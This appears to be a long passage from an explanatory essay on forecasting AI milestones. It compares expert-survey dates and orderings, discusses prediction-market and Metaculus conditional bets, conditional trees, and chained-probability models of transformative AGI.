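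Participants agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last or at the same time as another milestone. This is almost true by definition, since a machine that surpassed people at everything could also do what a child or a scientist does. Participants disagreed widely about the order of the other three milestones, and *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) includes some of their reasons.

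One expert thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test because a machine taking the test must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought both milestones needed the same types of intelligence, but a machine would also have to fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion to pass the Turing test. A third expected a program to pass a third-grade exam early, because better language processing might let it do so without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

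According to the second expert's argument, a machine needs both the intelligence for Nobel-quality science and convincing fakery to pass the Turing test, so it could not pass before it had that intelligence. GPT-4.5 is a counterexample for short tests, since it passed without showing any such scientific ability. Goertzel and colleagues saw no compelling reason for anyone to spend time and money teaching a computer to disguise its abilities, but GPT-4.5 needed only written instructions to play a particular character.

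Baum and colleagues noted that human development suggests the opposite order, because people learn to converse long before any of them does Nobel-quality science. Which milestone AI reached first depends on what counts as Nobel-quality work. Two developers of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. If its predictions count, AI reached the science milestone in 2020, five years before GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. The Turing test came first if the machine must choose its own problem and method, as a scientist does.

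AI Impacts warns that people who attend a conference on general AI are probably unusually optimistic about how soon it will arrive. If they only overestimate the pace of progress, their dates will be too early but their order could still be right. They may also be more likely than other researchers to expect one general-purpose system to reach several milestones, which would bring the dates closer together and make the order harder to predict.

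The organisers also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year, although a typing error made this $1 billion on some forms. Participants moved their dates by only a few years. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several feared that so much money would slow research. The question is unusual because it concerns an intervention on funding, which is a shared driver of the milestones. The answers look doubtful now, at least for conversation, since the company that made GPT-4.5 had spent billions of dollars on computing.

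### The order in the larger surveys

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In the resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median forecasts were 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in retail, 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2053 for working as a surgeon.

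These dates are respondents' estimates of when each milestone would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyses 296 responses to a similar survey run in late 2019. Zhang and colleagues changed the question to ask when somebody would achieve the milestone and make it public, which is easier to check. They also recalculated the 2016 dates in two ways. Both methods start by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, which gives their probability for every year. The first method is to average everyone's probabilities for each year. The second is to describe each person's curve by two parameters and build a group curve from the median of each. They preferred the second method because outliers affect it less.

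| Milestone | 2016, median parameters | 2016, average probabilities | 2019, median parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | 2022 |
| Win at poker | 2021 | 2020 | Already achieved |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2024 | 2022 | 2026 |
| Translate as well as an amateur | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Write a good history essay | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2031 | 2024 | 2028 |
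| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2033 | 2025 | 2024 |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects | 2034 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2056 | 2059 | 2044 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2058 | 2049 | 2034 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2059 | 2050 | 2030 |

The order of milestones in the 2016 survey depends heavily on which of two methods is used to calculate dates from the same answers. Among the 20 milestones with dates from that survey, sorting images of unfamiliar objects comes 14th by one method and fifth by the other. Proving new theorems comes about four years before matching the best Putnam entrants by one method and more than nine years after it by the other.

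A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the 18 milestones that appear in both surveys, the 2016 orderings produced by the two methods have a rank correlation of 0.76. The 2016 and 2019 orderings produced by the preferred method have a rank correlation of 0.71. Changing the calculation method therefore changed the order almost as much as three years of progress, different respondents and new wording did together.

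Small groups add to the uncertainty. In the 2016 survey, between 27 and 51 people dated each of the 18 milestones, and in the 2019 survey each person dated only three milestones. Nobody ranked the whole list, so the order in the table comes mostly from comparing different groups of respondents.

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey with almost the same questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which had 738 respondents, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778. It warns that much of the data from the 2019 survey is hard to compare with its own because the wording was changed.

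*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that several milestones in the 2023 survey received at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028. They include autonomously building a payment-processing website from scratch, creating a song that listeners cannot distinguish from a popular musician's new one, and autonomously downloading and fine-tuning a language model. This shared date doesn't show which of the three respondents expected first. A change in wording can also change what a milestone requires. In the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the song had to reach the US Top 40, so it had to sell or attract listeners as well as sound right.

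### How the 2016 order has fared

By January 2022, Zhang and colleagues had counted two of the 2016 milestones as achieved. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top human poker players in July 2019, about two years before the 2016 median. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, more than 13 years before the preferred 2016 median and about five years before the other 2016 median.

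The 2016 respondents were roughly right about how many milestones would be reached by January 2022, but they expected different ones. Their forecasts implied about four, with a 95% range of one to seven.

Zhang and colleagues did not score the order, but their table allows a rough check. A pair of milestones can be scored if at least one of them had happened by January 2022. Two milestones had happened by then and 18 had not, which gives 37 such pairs. The next table uses the dates from median parameters.

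| Pairs | Number | Correct in the 2016 order |
|---|---|---|
| Poker and each outstanding milestone | 18 | 17 |
| Atari and each outstanding milestone | 18 | 7 |
| Poker and Atari | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 25 |

The forecasters got 25 of the 37 pairs right, or 68%, where guessing would average 50%. If the milestones are ordered by average probability, Atari comes earlier and the score rises to 27, or 73%. Neither score is strong evidence of skill, because both depend on the positions of just two milestones. A random ordering would get at least 25 pairs right about 24% of the time.

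The score also depends on whether AI has met the milestone for the video game StarCraft, which is disputed. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server, but it did not beat the very best players, so Zhang and colleagues did not count the milestone as met. If they had, the 2016 order would have been right for 41 of 54 pairs, or 76%.

The 2019 respondents ranked the Atari milestone second out of 23, wrongly placing only Angry Birds ahead of it. But they answered about five months before DeepMind announced its result, and their median date was still four years too late.

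Respondents in both surveys forecast the earliest date for Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, but AI had still not reached that milestone in January 2022. Academic teams with modest computing resources had won the game's annual AI competition in most years. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large laboratory might already have been able to win but had not tried. The competition's organisers suspected that current deep-learning methods were unsuited to the game. If a large laboratory could have won, the 2016 respondents may have been right about what was feasible, even though their forecast looks wrong when judged by what had been achieved.

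Some of the other "outstanding" milestones may also have been feasible by then. Zhang and colleagues thought recent language models might be able to write a good history essay or answer factual questions, but knew of nobody who had tested them against the survey's exact criteria. The Python milestone may have been feasible too, since OpenAI released Codex, which could write short programs from a description, in 2021. No robot could yet fold laundry as fast as a shop employee. Respondents in 2016 had expected the laundry milestone about seven years before the Python one, which looks like the mistake Moravec had warned about.

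### Every task and every occupation

The largest puzzle in these surveys concerns two milestones that seem almost identical. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* applies the same standard to every occupation. Both milestones are defined by what is feasible, so either could be reached without employers replacing anyone.

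| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | In 45 years | In 120 years | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is a collection of tasks, HLMI implies full automation, so full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any date. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. They gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, so its probability in 2047 must have been between 10% and 50%. It would make more sense for full automation to have the earlier date, because some tasks may belong to no occupation.

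One reading is that the two questions describe the same event and that the wording changes the answer. Their instructions and contexts also differ. The HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about full automation follows others about particular jobs, which may remind people of everything a surgeon or a shop assistant has to do.

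Question wording affects the dates people give in these surveys. Zhang and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, and asked others for the probability after 10, 20 and 50 years. People who received the first version gave timelines about 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues report 57%, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, so the wait is multiplied by e^(−0.57), or about 0.57. They caution that none of the significant results in this analysis would remain significant after a correction for testing many variables at once.

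An effect of that size would turn a 24-year wait into a 42-year one. The 2023 respondents expected to wait 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation, so that effect is too small to explain the gap, though a stronger effect of a different kind could.

Respondents may instead think an occupation is more than its separate tasks. A machine might draft any letter, read any scan and answer any question better than a doctor, but still be unable to run a clinic, where someone has to notice which task needs doing and deal with cases that nobody anticipated. On this reading, respondents took "every task" to mean every well-defined piece of work. The survey's definition of HLMI does not include this restriction, but the word "task" is vague enough to allow it.

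The gap has persisted through three surveys, but the organisers kept the questions nearly identical, so it could reflect either the wording or a real difference between the milestones. A better test would be to ask the same people both questions and then point out that one milestone seems to imply the other. Respondents who were misled by the wording should bring their dates together, while those who saw a real difference should be able to name an occupation that would still exist after HLMI. The published dates are group figures, so they do not show that any one respondent held contradictory views.

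One survey of AI experts gives two dates, 2047 and 2116, that could be cited as when they expect machines to outperform people. Anyone working out whether another milestone comes before or after human-level AI first has to choose between these dates.

### Do the dates move together?

In 2016, respondents seemed to regard some milestones as almost equivalent to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Based on median parameters, there was an even chance of HLMI by 2058, of an AI-written bestselling novel by late 2058, and of AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest by late 2059. Taken literally, these dates mean machines would do every job-related task better than people before they could match the best students in that contest.

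By 2019 the forecast dates were no longer close together. The date for the novel had moved 25 years closer and the date for the Putnam contest 29 years closer, but the date for human-level machine intelligence was 2060. Overall, 13 of the 18 repeated milestones had moved closer. Researchers may have decided that machines could write novels or win mathematics contests without being able to do everything else, as Hofstadter had decided about chess. AI systems have since produced results in research mathematics while people still do most jobs, which fits the later view better.

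Changes in wording make this comparison less convincing. In 2019, human-level intelligence required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker, an easier standard than every task. The easier standard should have brought the date closer, so it is more striking that the date did not move. But Zhang and colleagues also changed the milestone questions. Some 2016 respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, while the corresponding group in 2019 gave probabilities for one, five and ten. The shorter periods may have led people to give earlier dates. Most of the changes for individual milestones were not statistically significant.

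Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether people who expected human-level intelligence sooner also expected the other milestones sooner. Using 782 milestone forecasts from 266 respondents, they compared the logarithms of each person's expected waits for a milestone and for human-level intelligence. One version of their model gave each milestone its own fixed starting level, and the other treated the differences between milestones as random.

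| Model | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between milestones | 0.067 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Random differences between milestones | 0.045 | 0.164 | 0.785 |

The p-values, which give the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if there were none, provide no evidence of a link in either model. A coefficient of 0.067 means that someone who expected to wait twice as long for human-level intelligence would expect to wait only about 5% longer for a milestone, since 2^0.067 is about 1.05.

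If respondents differed only about the overall pace of progress, the coefficient would be 1, because a respondent who expected one wait to be twice as long as another respondent did would expect the same of every wait. The 95% confidence interval for the first model, about −0.26 to 0.39, excludes 1. This is evidence against that assumption, but a weaker link remains possible. At the upper end of the interval, doubling the expected wait for human-level intelligence would go with a 31% longer expected wait for a milestone.

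Errors in the dates could also hide a link. Each date comes from a curve fitted to three answers, and those answers depend on how the question is worded. Such random error in the date for human-level intelligence pushes the estimated coefficient towards zero. The models also use one coefficient for all the milestones, so a strong link with proving theorems could be masked by weak links with video games and furniture assembly.

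Even a precise coefficient of zero would not show that respondents saw the milestones as independent. One person might expect a machine to write a bestselling novel in 5 years and reach human-level intelligence in 60, while another expects 15 and 40. The person with the earlier date for the novel has the later date for human-level intelligence. Yet both put the novel first, so both could believe that no machine will reach human-level intelligence before it can write a bestseller.

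Dates could also be strongly correlated even if each person thought that news about one milestone had no bearing on the others, because some people might be optimistic by temperament and give early dates for everything. The test compares different people's dates, so it doesn't directly measure perceived dependence, which is how one person would change one forecast on learning the outcome of another.

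### Questions the surveys leave out

It is hard to work out the probability that one milestone comes before another from respondents' dates without knowing how they would revise their forecasts. The 2016 median was 2025.3 for writing a good history essay and 2026.6 for transcribing speech in a noisy room. For both, the 25% and 75% dates were 7.5 years apart. If the two dates are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the essay has only about a 57% chance of coming first. If all the uncertainty is about a pace of progress common to both, the essay always comes first, and the survey results are consistent with either case.

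A survey could ask respondents for a date for HLMI, then ask what date they would give if they learned that a machine had written a bestselling novel by 2030, and what date if they learned that none had. The difference would show how much the news would affect their forecasts. The survey would need a separate question to find out whether respondents thought writing novels would help bring about HLMI. Answers that broke the consistency rules would help identify respondents who had misunderstood.

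Surveying the same people before and after a milestone is reached can also show how they connect it with others. Zhang and colleagues matched the answers of 49 people who took part in both 2016 and 2019. Between the two surveys, Pluribus won at poker about two years ahead of the 2016 forecast. The group's date for HLMI moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. If they had taken the win as a sign of faster progress in general, the date should have moved earlier. But Pluribus was a special-purpose system, so they had little reason to revise their forecasts for other tasks, and three years of other news could have affected their answers. Regular surveys of a standing panel, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), leave less time for other news to affect the answers.

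## Conditional bets, prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Surveys rarely ask experts how learning that AI had reached one milestone would change their forecast for another, but traders can bet on this. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) proposed public markets, which he called "idea futures", for betting on disputed scientific questions. He noted that scientists had recently bet on computer chess, among other subjects.

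In a prediction market, a ticket might pay $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020. If it sells for 23 cents, the traders together give the landing about a 23% chance. Such a price is a forecast about the date of one milestone. To price the connection between two milestones, Hanson needed a bet on one claim given another.

### Betting on one milestone given another

Hanson's mathematical appendix in *Idea Futures* gives the terms of a conditional bet. A buyer betting on A given B pays the price P(A given B). The buyer gets that money back if B does not happen, receives $1 if both A and B happen, and gets nothing if B happens without A.

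Let A be the event that a computer passes the Turing test by some deadline, and B the event that a computer beats the chess champion by the same deadline. Suppose the price is $0.30, which was the value of P(A given B) in the shared-driver account.

| Outcome | Buyer receives | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1.00 | $0.70 | −$0.70 |
| Chess only | 0 | −$0.30 | $0.30 |
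| Turing only | $0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | $0.30 | 0 | 0 |

A buyer who thinks the right probability is 40% expects to make 0.4 × $0.70 − 0.6 × $0.30, or 10 cents, if a computer beats the champion. Before the chess result is known, the buyer's expected profit is 6 cents if the chance of a chess win is 60%, and 2 cents if it is 20%. The chance of a chess win affects the size of the expected profit but not whether the bet is worth making, so someone who understands how the two milestones are linked can trade on the link without having an opinion about chess computers.

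Hanson's market includes a bank that splits money into tickets. For $1, the bank issues one ticket that pays $1 if a computer beats the champion and another that pays $1 if none does. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one of them will pay. It can split the first ticket again, into "chess and Turing" and "chess without Turing". To make the conditional bet, the buyer splits 30 cents into "30 cents if chess" and "30 cents if no chess", keeps the second ticket, and swaps the first for another trader's "$1 if chess and Turing". If no computer beats the champion, both swapped tickets are worthless, so neither trader gains or loses from the swap.

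### Arbitrage between linked prices

Suppose a $1 ticket on a chess win costs $0.60, the conditional bet costs $0.30, and a $1 ticket on both milestones costs $0.15. A trader can buy the ticket on both and spend $0.12 on a ticket that pays $0.30 if there is no chess win. This package costs $0.27 and pays the same as the conditional bet in every outcome, so the trader can sell it as a conditional bet for $0.30 and keep $0.03.

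Other traders will do the same, raising the price of the package and lowering that of the conditional bet. The opportunity disappears when the price of the ticket on both equals the price of a chess win times the conditional price. If only the price of the ticket on both changes, it ends at $0.18. Hanson expected "coherence specialists" to make a living from such discrepancies and so keep the prices of many linked claims consistent.

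Arbitrage makes prices consistent but not necessarily accurate. Prices can be consistent whether they imply that the milestones are independent or that chess is a strict precondition. Moving consistent prices closer to the truth requires traders who know something about AI.

The trader in this example makes the three cents at once because the bank lets people combine tickets. On a site that runs the three bets separately, the trader might have to hold them until the deadline. Over ten years, a three-cent profit on 27 cents is about 1% a year, so few people would bother. Hanson's remedy was to let traders stake shares or interest-bearing bonds, which would earn a return while they waited.

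Players first tried the idea on the web with play money. In June 1996, between Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov, Hanson's web page *Idea Futures* reported that the Foresight Exchange, a game started by Sean Morgan, had more than 1,500 players and 200 questions. Players could add their own questions. Hanson thought the odds were often too optimistic and that real money would improve them, but betting on such questions was illegal in most of the world. He quoted no odds on chess or the Turing test, so his description does not show whether players thought the two were linked.

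### Conditional pairs and gaps between milestones

On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy but do not trade with each other. Since February 2023 they have been able to link two questions, a "parent" and a "child" (Metaculus, *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, 2023). Forecasters give the probability of the child twice, once assuming that the parent resolves as yes and once assuming that it resolves as no. In an early Metaculus example, the parent was whether Bing would have at least 5% of the search engine market in March 2024, and the child was about a decline at Google's owner, Alphabet.

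For chess and the Turing test, a forecaster who held the shared-driver account would enter 0.30 and 0.05. Metaculus later added pairs in which the answer to the child question is a date, such as when people will reach Mars if SpaceX does or does not reach orbit. Such pairs are close to the question missing from the expert surveys.

Some Metaculus questions are about the gap between two milestones. In October 2025, 41 forecasters gave a median of 1.33 years between a pass of the "silver" Turing test, the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, and the development of an AGI (artificial general intelligence) system. Such questions presuppose the order of the milestones, which in this case may follow from the definitions. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier wording of the "weakly general AI" question, makes a silver-type pass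 one of the conditions for AGI. If the 41 forecasters had that definition in mind, AGI could not come before the pass.

A few questions are explicitly about which milestone will come first. Later in 2026, 92 Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.5% chance that people will upload a human mind to a computer before AGI exists.

### The "weakly general AI" question

About 1,800 forecasters have answered this question, which requires every condition to be met. The last column of the table lists the models that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said had met each condition. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported his post in February.

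| Condition | Required result | Mollick's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliable passes of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal | GPT-4.5 |
| Ambiguous pronouns (Winograd schemas) | At least 90% correct | GPT-3 |
| Mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | As good as the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the pages | GPT-4 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | None |

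Mollick counted every condition as met except the Atari game. But he credited three different models, and the rules require a single unified system that can, for example, explain its answer to an exam problem and describe what it is doing in the game. A single newer model could probably meet both the second and third conditions. The Turing condition is more doubtful, because GPT-4.5 passed with volunteer judges, and Metaculus's administrators have pointed out that Loebner judges asked the chatbots Winograd-type questions. Mollick's count was not a ruling by Metaculus, and the question stayed open.

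Forecasters may not have seen the game as the main obstacle. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median of February 2026 for an AI that learns the game in under 30 minutes, far less than 100 hours. The median for weakly general AI that day was over a year later. Only 61 people had forecast on the game question, though, compared with 1,674 for weakly general AI.

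The table tracks the medians for weakly general AI and for a harder question about the "first general AI". One condition of the harder question is a two-hour Turing test in which participants can also send images and audio.

| When forecast | Weakly general AI | Wait | First general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 32 months | July 2032 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months | |
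| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months | |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | About a year | November 2030 |

The forecast time remaining until the milestone fell by about 11 months between Metaculus's February and July 2025 forecasts. It then stayed at about two years until June 2026, despite a year of AI progress. An older median date had already passed by then. A user who opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* recorded a Metaculus median of 18 October 2025. Twelve days after that date, the median on the question page by Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, was almost exactly two years later.

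After June 2026, the median dates for both milestones moved earlier, by about ten months for weakly general AI and more than two years for general AI. Forecasters who read the same news as evidence about the overall pace of progress would move both dates in the same direction. But between October 2025 and June 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the median for general AI moved four months earlier.

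Adding or subtracting such medians can produce false contradictions. Later in 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a superintelligent AI a median of 28.1 months after the first weak AGI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI, as if superintelligence would come first. But the upper quartile for the gap is 117 months, which means forecasters saw a 25% chance of an even longer gap. A rough calculation, which fits curves to the published quartiles and treats the wait for weak AGI and the gap after it as independent, gives superintelligence about a 40% chance of arriving by November 2030, compared with 50% for general AI, so the forecasts do not contradict each other.

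### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and the long Turing test

Two Turing test forecasts do look contradictory. Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus forecasters whether Kurzweil would win his bet with Kapor that a computer would pass the test in two-hour interviews by the end of 2029. The 525 forecasters gave this an 85% chance on 30 October 2025.

That month, 175 forecasters also gave a median date of 10 May 2029 for the event in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), with quartiles of November 2026 and October 2033. Their forecasts therefore implied a 50% to 75% chance of such a pass by the end of 2029, or about 55% when interpolating between the quartiles.

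A machine that won the bet would very probably also have passed a long, informed and adversarial test, so winning the bet should not be more likely than passing that test. The long test is also scored fairly leniently, since the machine only has to persuade half the judges that it is more human than a fifth of the human participants. The long test does require all the human participants to try to stop the machine from passing, which the organisers of the bet might not require, but this difference would have to account for at least ten percentage points to justify the 85%.

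The bet also depends on somebody holding the right test. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the rules of *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* count only the test that the Long Now Foundation arranges. Manifold had two similar markets on the bet, at 52% and 55%, on 24 November 2025, according to its *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. These prices fit the Metaculus date for the long test much better than Metaculus's own 85% does.

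The mismatch had lasted for some time. According to the description of Manifold's *AGI When?*, the Metaculus forecast for the bet was earlier about 88%, with a median of July 2028. The long-test median on Metaculus was December 2028 in February 2025 and April 2029 by September, when the bet was at 85%. If these were market prices, a trader could respond to the gap by buying the cheaper bet and selling the more expensive one. A Metaculus forecaster can only enter a better forecast on each question, which has little effect among hundreds of others.

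### Conditional trees

Anyone can propose a conditional pair, so many pairs may link events that have little to do with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a way to find informative ones. In its study *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to start with a distant outcome and work out which nearer events would change their forecast of it. The result is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events linked to it.

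The case study, on the risk from AI, ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The distant outcome, or "ultimate question", was whether AI would reduce the human population to fewer than 5,000 before 2100. The researchers identified four nearer-term questions as the most informative, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put each in a conditional pair with the ultimate question.

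To rank such questions, researchers need a measure of how much an answer is worth. *Value of information* is the usual name for it. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well language models think up informative questions, or "cruxes", starts from four quantities. The current forecast of the ultimate question is p, the probability that the crux resolves as yes is q, and the forecast will become p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no. These must satisfy

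p = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀

A forecaster therefore cannot expect in advance to move in a particular direction. A crux is valuable if the forecast will move a long way in one direction or the other. One simple measure is the average squared movement:

V = q(p₁ − p)² + (1 − q)(p₀ − p)²

This equals how much the answer reduces the expected squared error of the forecast. For example, the ultimate question could be the Turing test, with p = 0.2, and the crux could be a chess win, with q = 0.6. The expected squared error before any news is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

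| Account | After a chess win | After no chess win | V | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared driver | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 9% |
| Strict precondition | 0.33 | 0 | 0.027 | 17% |

Even if beating the chess champion were a strict precondition for passing the Turing test, learning whether a computer had done it would remove only a sixth of the expected error. A necessary condition can be a poor crux when it is likely to be met anyway. The measure also gives the same shares, 9% and 17%, when the Turing test is the crux and chess is the ultimate question, so forecasters cannot tell from a high value which milestone depends on the other.

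*CruxBench* uses forecasts from a real platform, taken just before the crux resolves and again afterwards. Only one outcome of the crux happens, but the law of total probability allows an estimate of the forecast under the other. If a chess win had a 60% chance and news of it raises the Turing forecast from 0.20 to 0.30, the forecast after no win should have been (0.20 − 0.6 × 0.30)/0.4, or 0.05. This works only if no other news moved the forecast and the crowd's forecasts were consistent.

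The value of the four questions in the AI study depends on forecasters' judgement of how much the answers would change their forecasts. Nobody can confirm before 2100 that the population never fell below 5,000, so checking whether these were the right events to watch will take a long time.

The trees can still help people find out why they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes how a forecaster can reuse another person's questions, fill in different probabilities and see what follows. Two people who both give a 20% chance that a computer will pass the Turing test might discover that one would lower that estimate to zero if chess computers failed, while the other would hardly change it.

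### Bets that lapse and markets with few traders

The conditional bet on chess and the Turing test has a 40% chance of ending in a refund. Going by the Metaculus forecast, a bet on what AGI would do if mind uploading came first has a 99.5% chance of ending in a refund. A trader who correctly spotted that this second bet was priced ten cents too low would therefore expect to make only a twentieth of a cent from it.

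Metaculus scores only the branch of a conditional pair whose condition is met, so it cannot score the difference between the two forecasts, which expresses how the events are linked. If a computer beats the chess champion, a forecaster who gave 0.30 for that case and 0.05 for the other gets the same score on the pair as one who gave 0.30 for both. Careless answers would lower a forecaster's average over many pairs if some conditions were met and others were not, but AI milestones are too few and too slow for this to be much of a check.

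The price of a conditional bet reflects what learning of an event would tell bettors, as well as what the event would cause. Metaculus users make the two harder to separate when they list "key factors" for weakly general AI and vote on them. In October 2025, the top factor on Anthony's question page was a Chinese war over Taiwan, which users had marked as making the milestone earlier. They might have meant that a war would speed up research, or that China would be more likely to attack if it saw powerful AI coming. A government deciding whether to prevent a war would need to know which they meant.

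Many of the linked questions have few participants. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had five forecasters. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question, had 23 traders and an expected year of 2036. The Metaculus date of 2030 is not directly comparable because it is a median, while Manifold's expected year is an average, which a small chance of a very late date can raise.

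Hanson suggested that a sponsor could fund an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell and changes its prices after each trade. The sponsor can lose only a limited amount, and the money goes to traders who move the price towards the right answer. This could help with conditional bets, which would otherwise attract even fewer traders than bets on the separate milestones.

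Prices can move oddly even in a well-known market. The expected year in *AGI When?*, a Manifold market on a high-quality adversarial Turing test, was 2031 in April 2025 and 2046 by May 2026. AI systems improved a great deal in between, so a few large trades or doubts about how the market would resolve are likelier explanations than a 15-year delay in the milestone.

### Deciding whether the milestone has happened

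A forecaster on one of these sites has to predict how the question will be judged as well as what will happen. Under the earlier wording of the weakly general AI question, either a demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers can settle it. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses vote. A laboratory could therefore bring the resolution date forward by years by making a credible claim, or delay it by never trying the Atari game.

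The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 was to be decided by agreement among "industry experts". One trader rejected this rule, saying such experts are biased. Another bet against the milestone purely because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. With looser rules, that trader could have held the same view of AI and made the opposite bet.

A proper test can also cost more than a small market can pay. Hanson's solution was an "audit lottery". Suppose a market holds $10, the judge charges $5 and the rules allow at most 10% of the money to be spent on judging. Only $1 is available for the judge, so the market stakes all $10 on a one-in-five chance of turning it into $50. If the gamble succeeds, the judge gets $5 and the tickets are worth more. If it fails, the tickets are worthless and nobody needs a verdict. Traders still have a reason to bet honestly, because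 the average payout stays the same apart from the fee. The Kurzweil–Kapor test requires 24 hours of interviews, so it would suit such a lottery.

### Consistency tests and automated forecasters

Arbitrage alone may not make a market much more accurate, since Paleka and colleagues saw no improvement when they removed the contradictions from a language model's forecasts.

Language models have since become much stronger forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus's best human forecasters beat the bots in each of four quarterly comparisons, and still beat every individual bot in May 2026. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These contests reward accuracy on separate events, so a bot could win and still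 be poor at judging how two milestones are linked.

The owner of a forecasting bot can give it a snapshot of past data, then change the data and rerun the forecast, which nobody can do with a person. A researcher could supply the news up to May 1997, once with Deep Blue's victory and once without it, and compare the bot's dates for the Turing test. The difference would measure how much the chess result changes the bot's forecast. The main difficulty is that a model trained on later text already has information about how long the Turing test took.

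## Forecasting models that chain milestones together

A market price or a date from a survey rarely comes with the reasoning behind it. Some forecasters write out their reasoning as a sequence of milestones and estimate each step. They can multiply the probabilities of the steps to get the chance that all of them happen by a deadline, or add the times between steps to get a date.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

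In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest that used a demanding definition of AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

Each figure in the "published" column assumes that all earlier steps have succeeded. The last column halves the chance of failure at every step after the first.

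| Step, by 2043 | Published | Failure halved |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | 70% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 58% |
| Companies produce cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 73% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 85% |
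| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 85% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 97.5% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 9.0% |

The published product is

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

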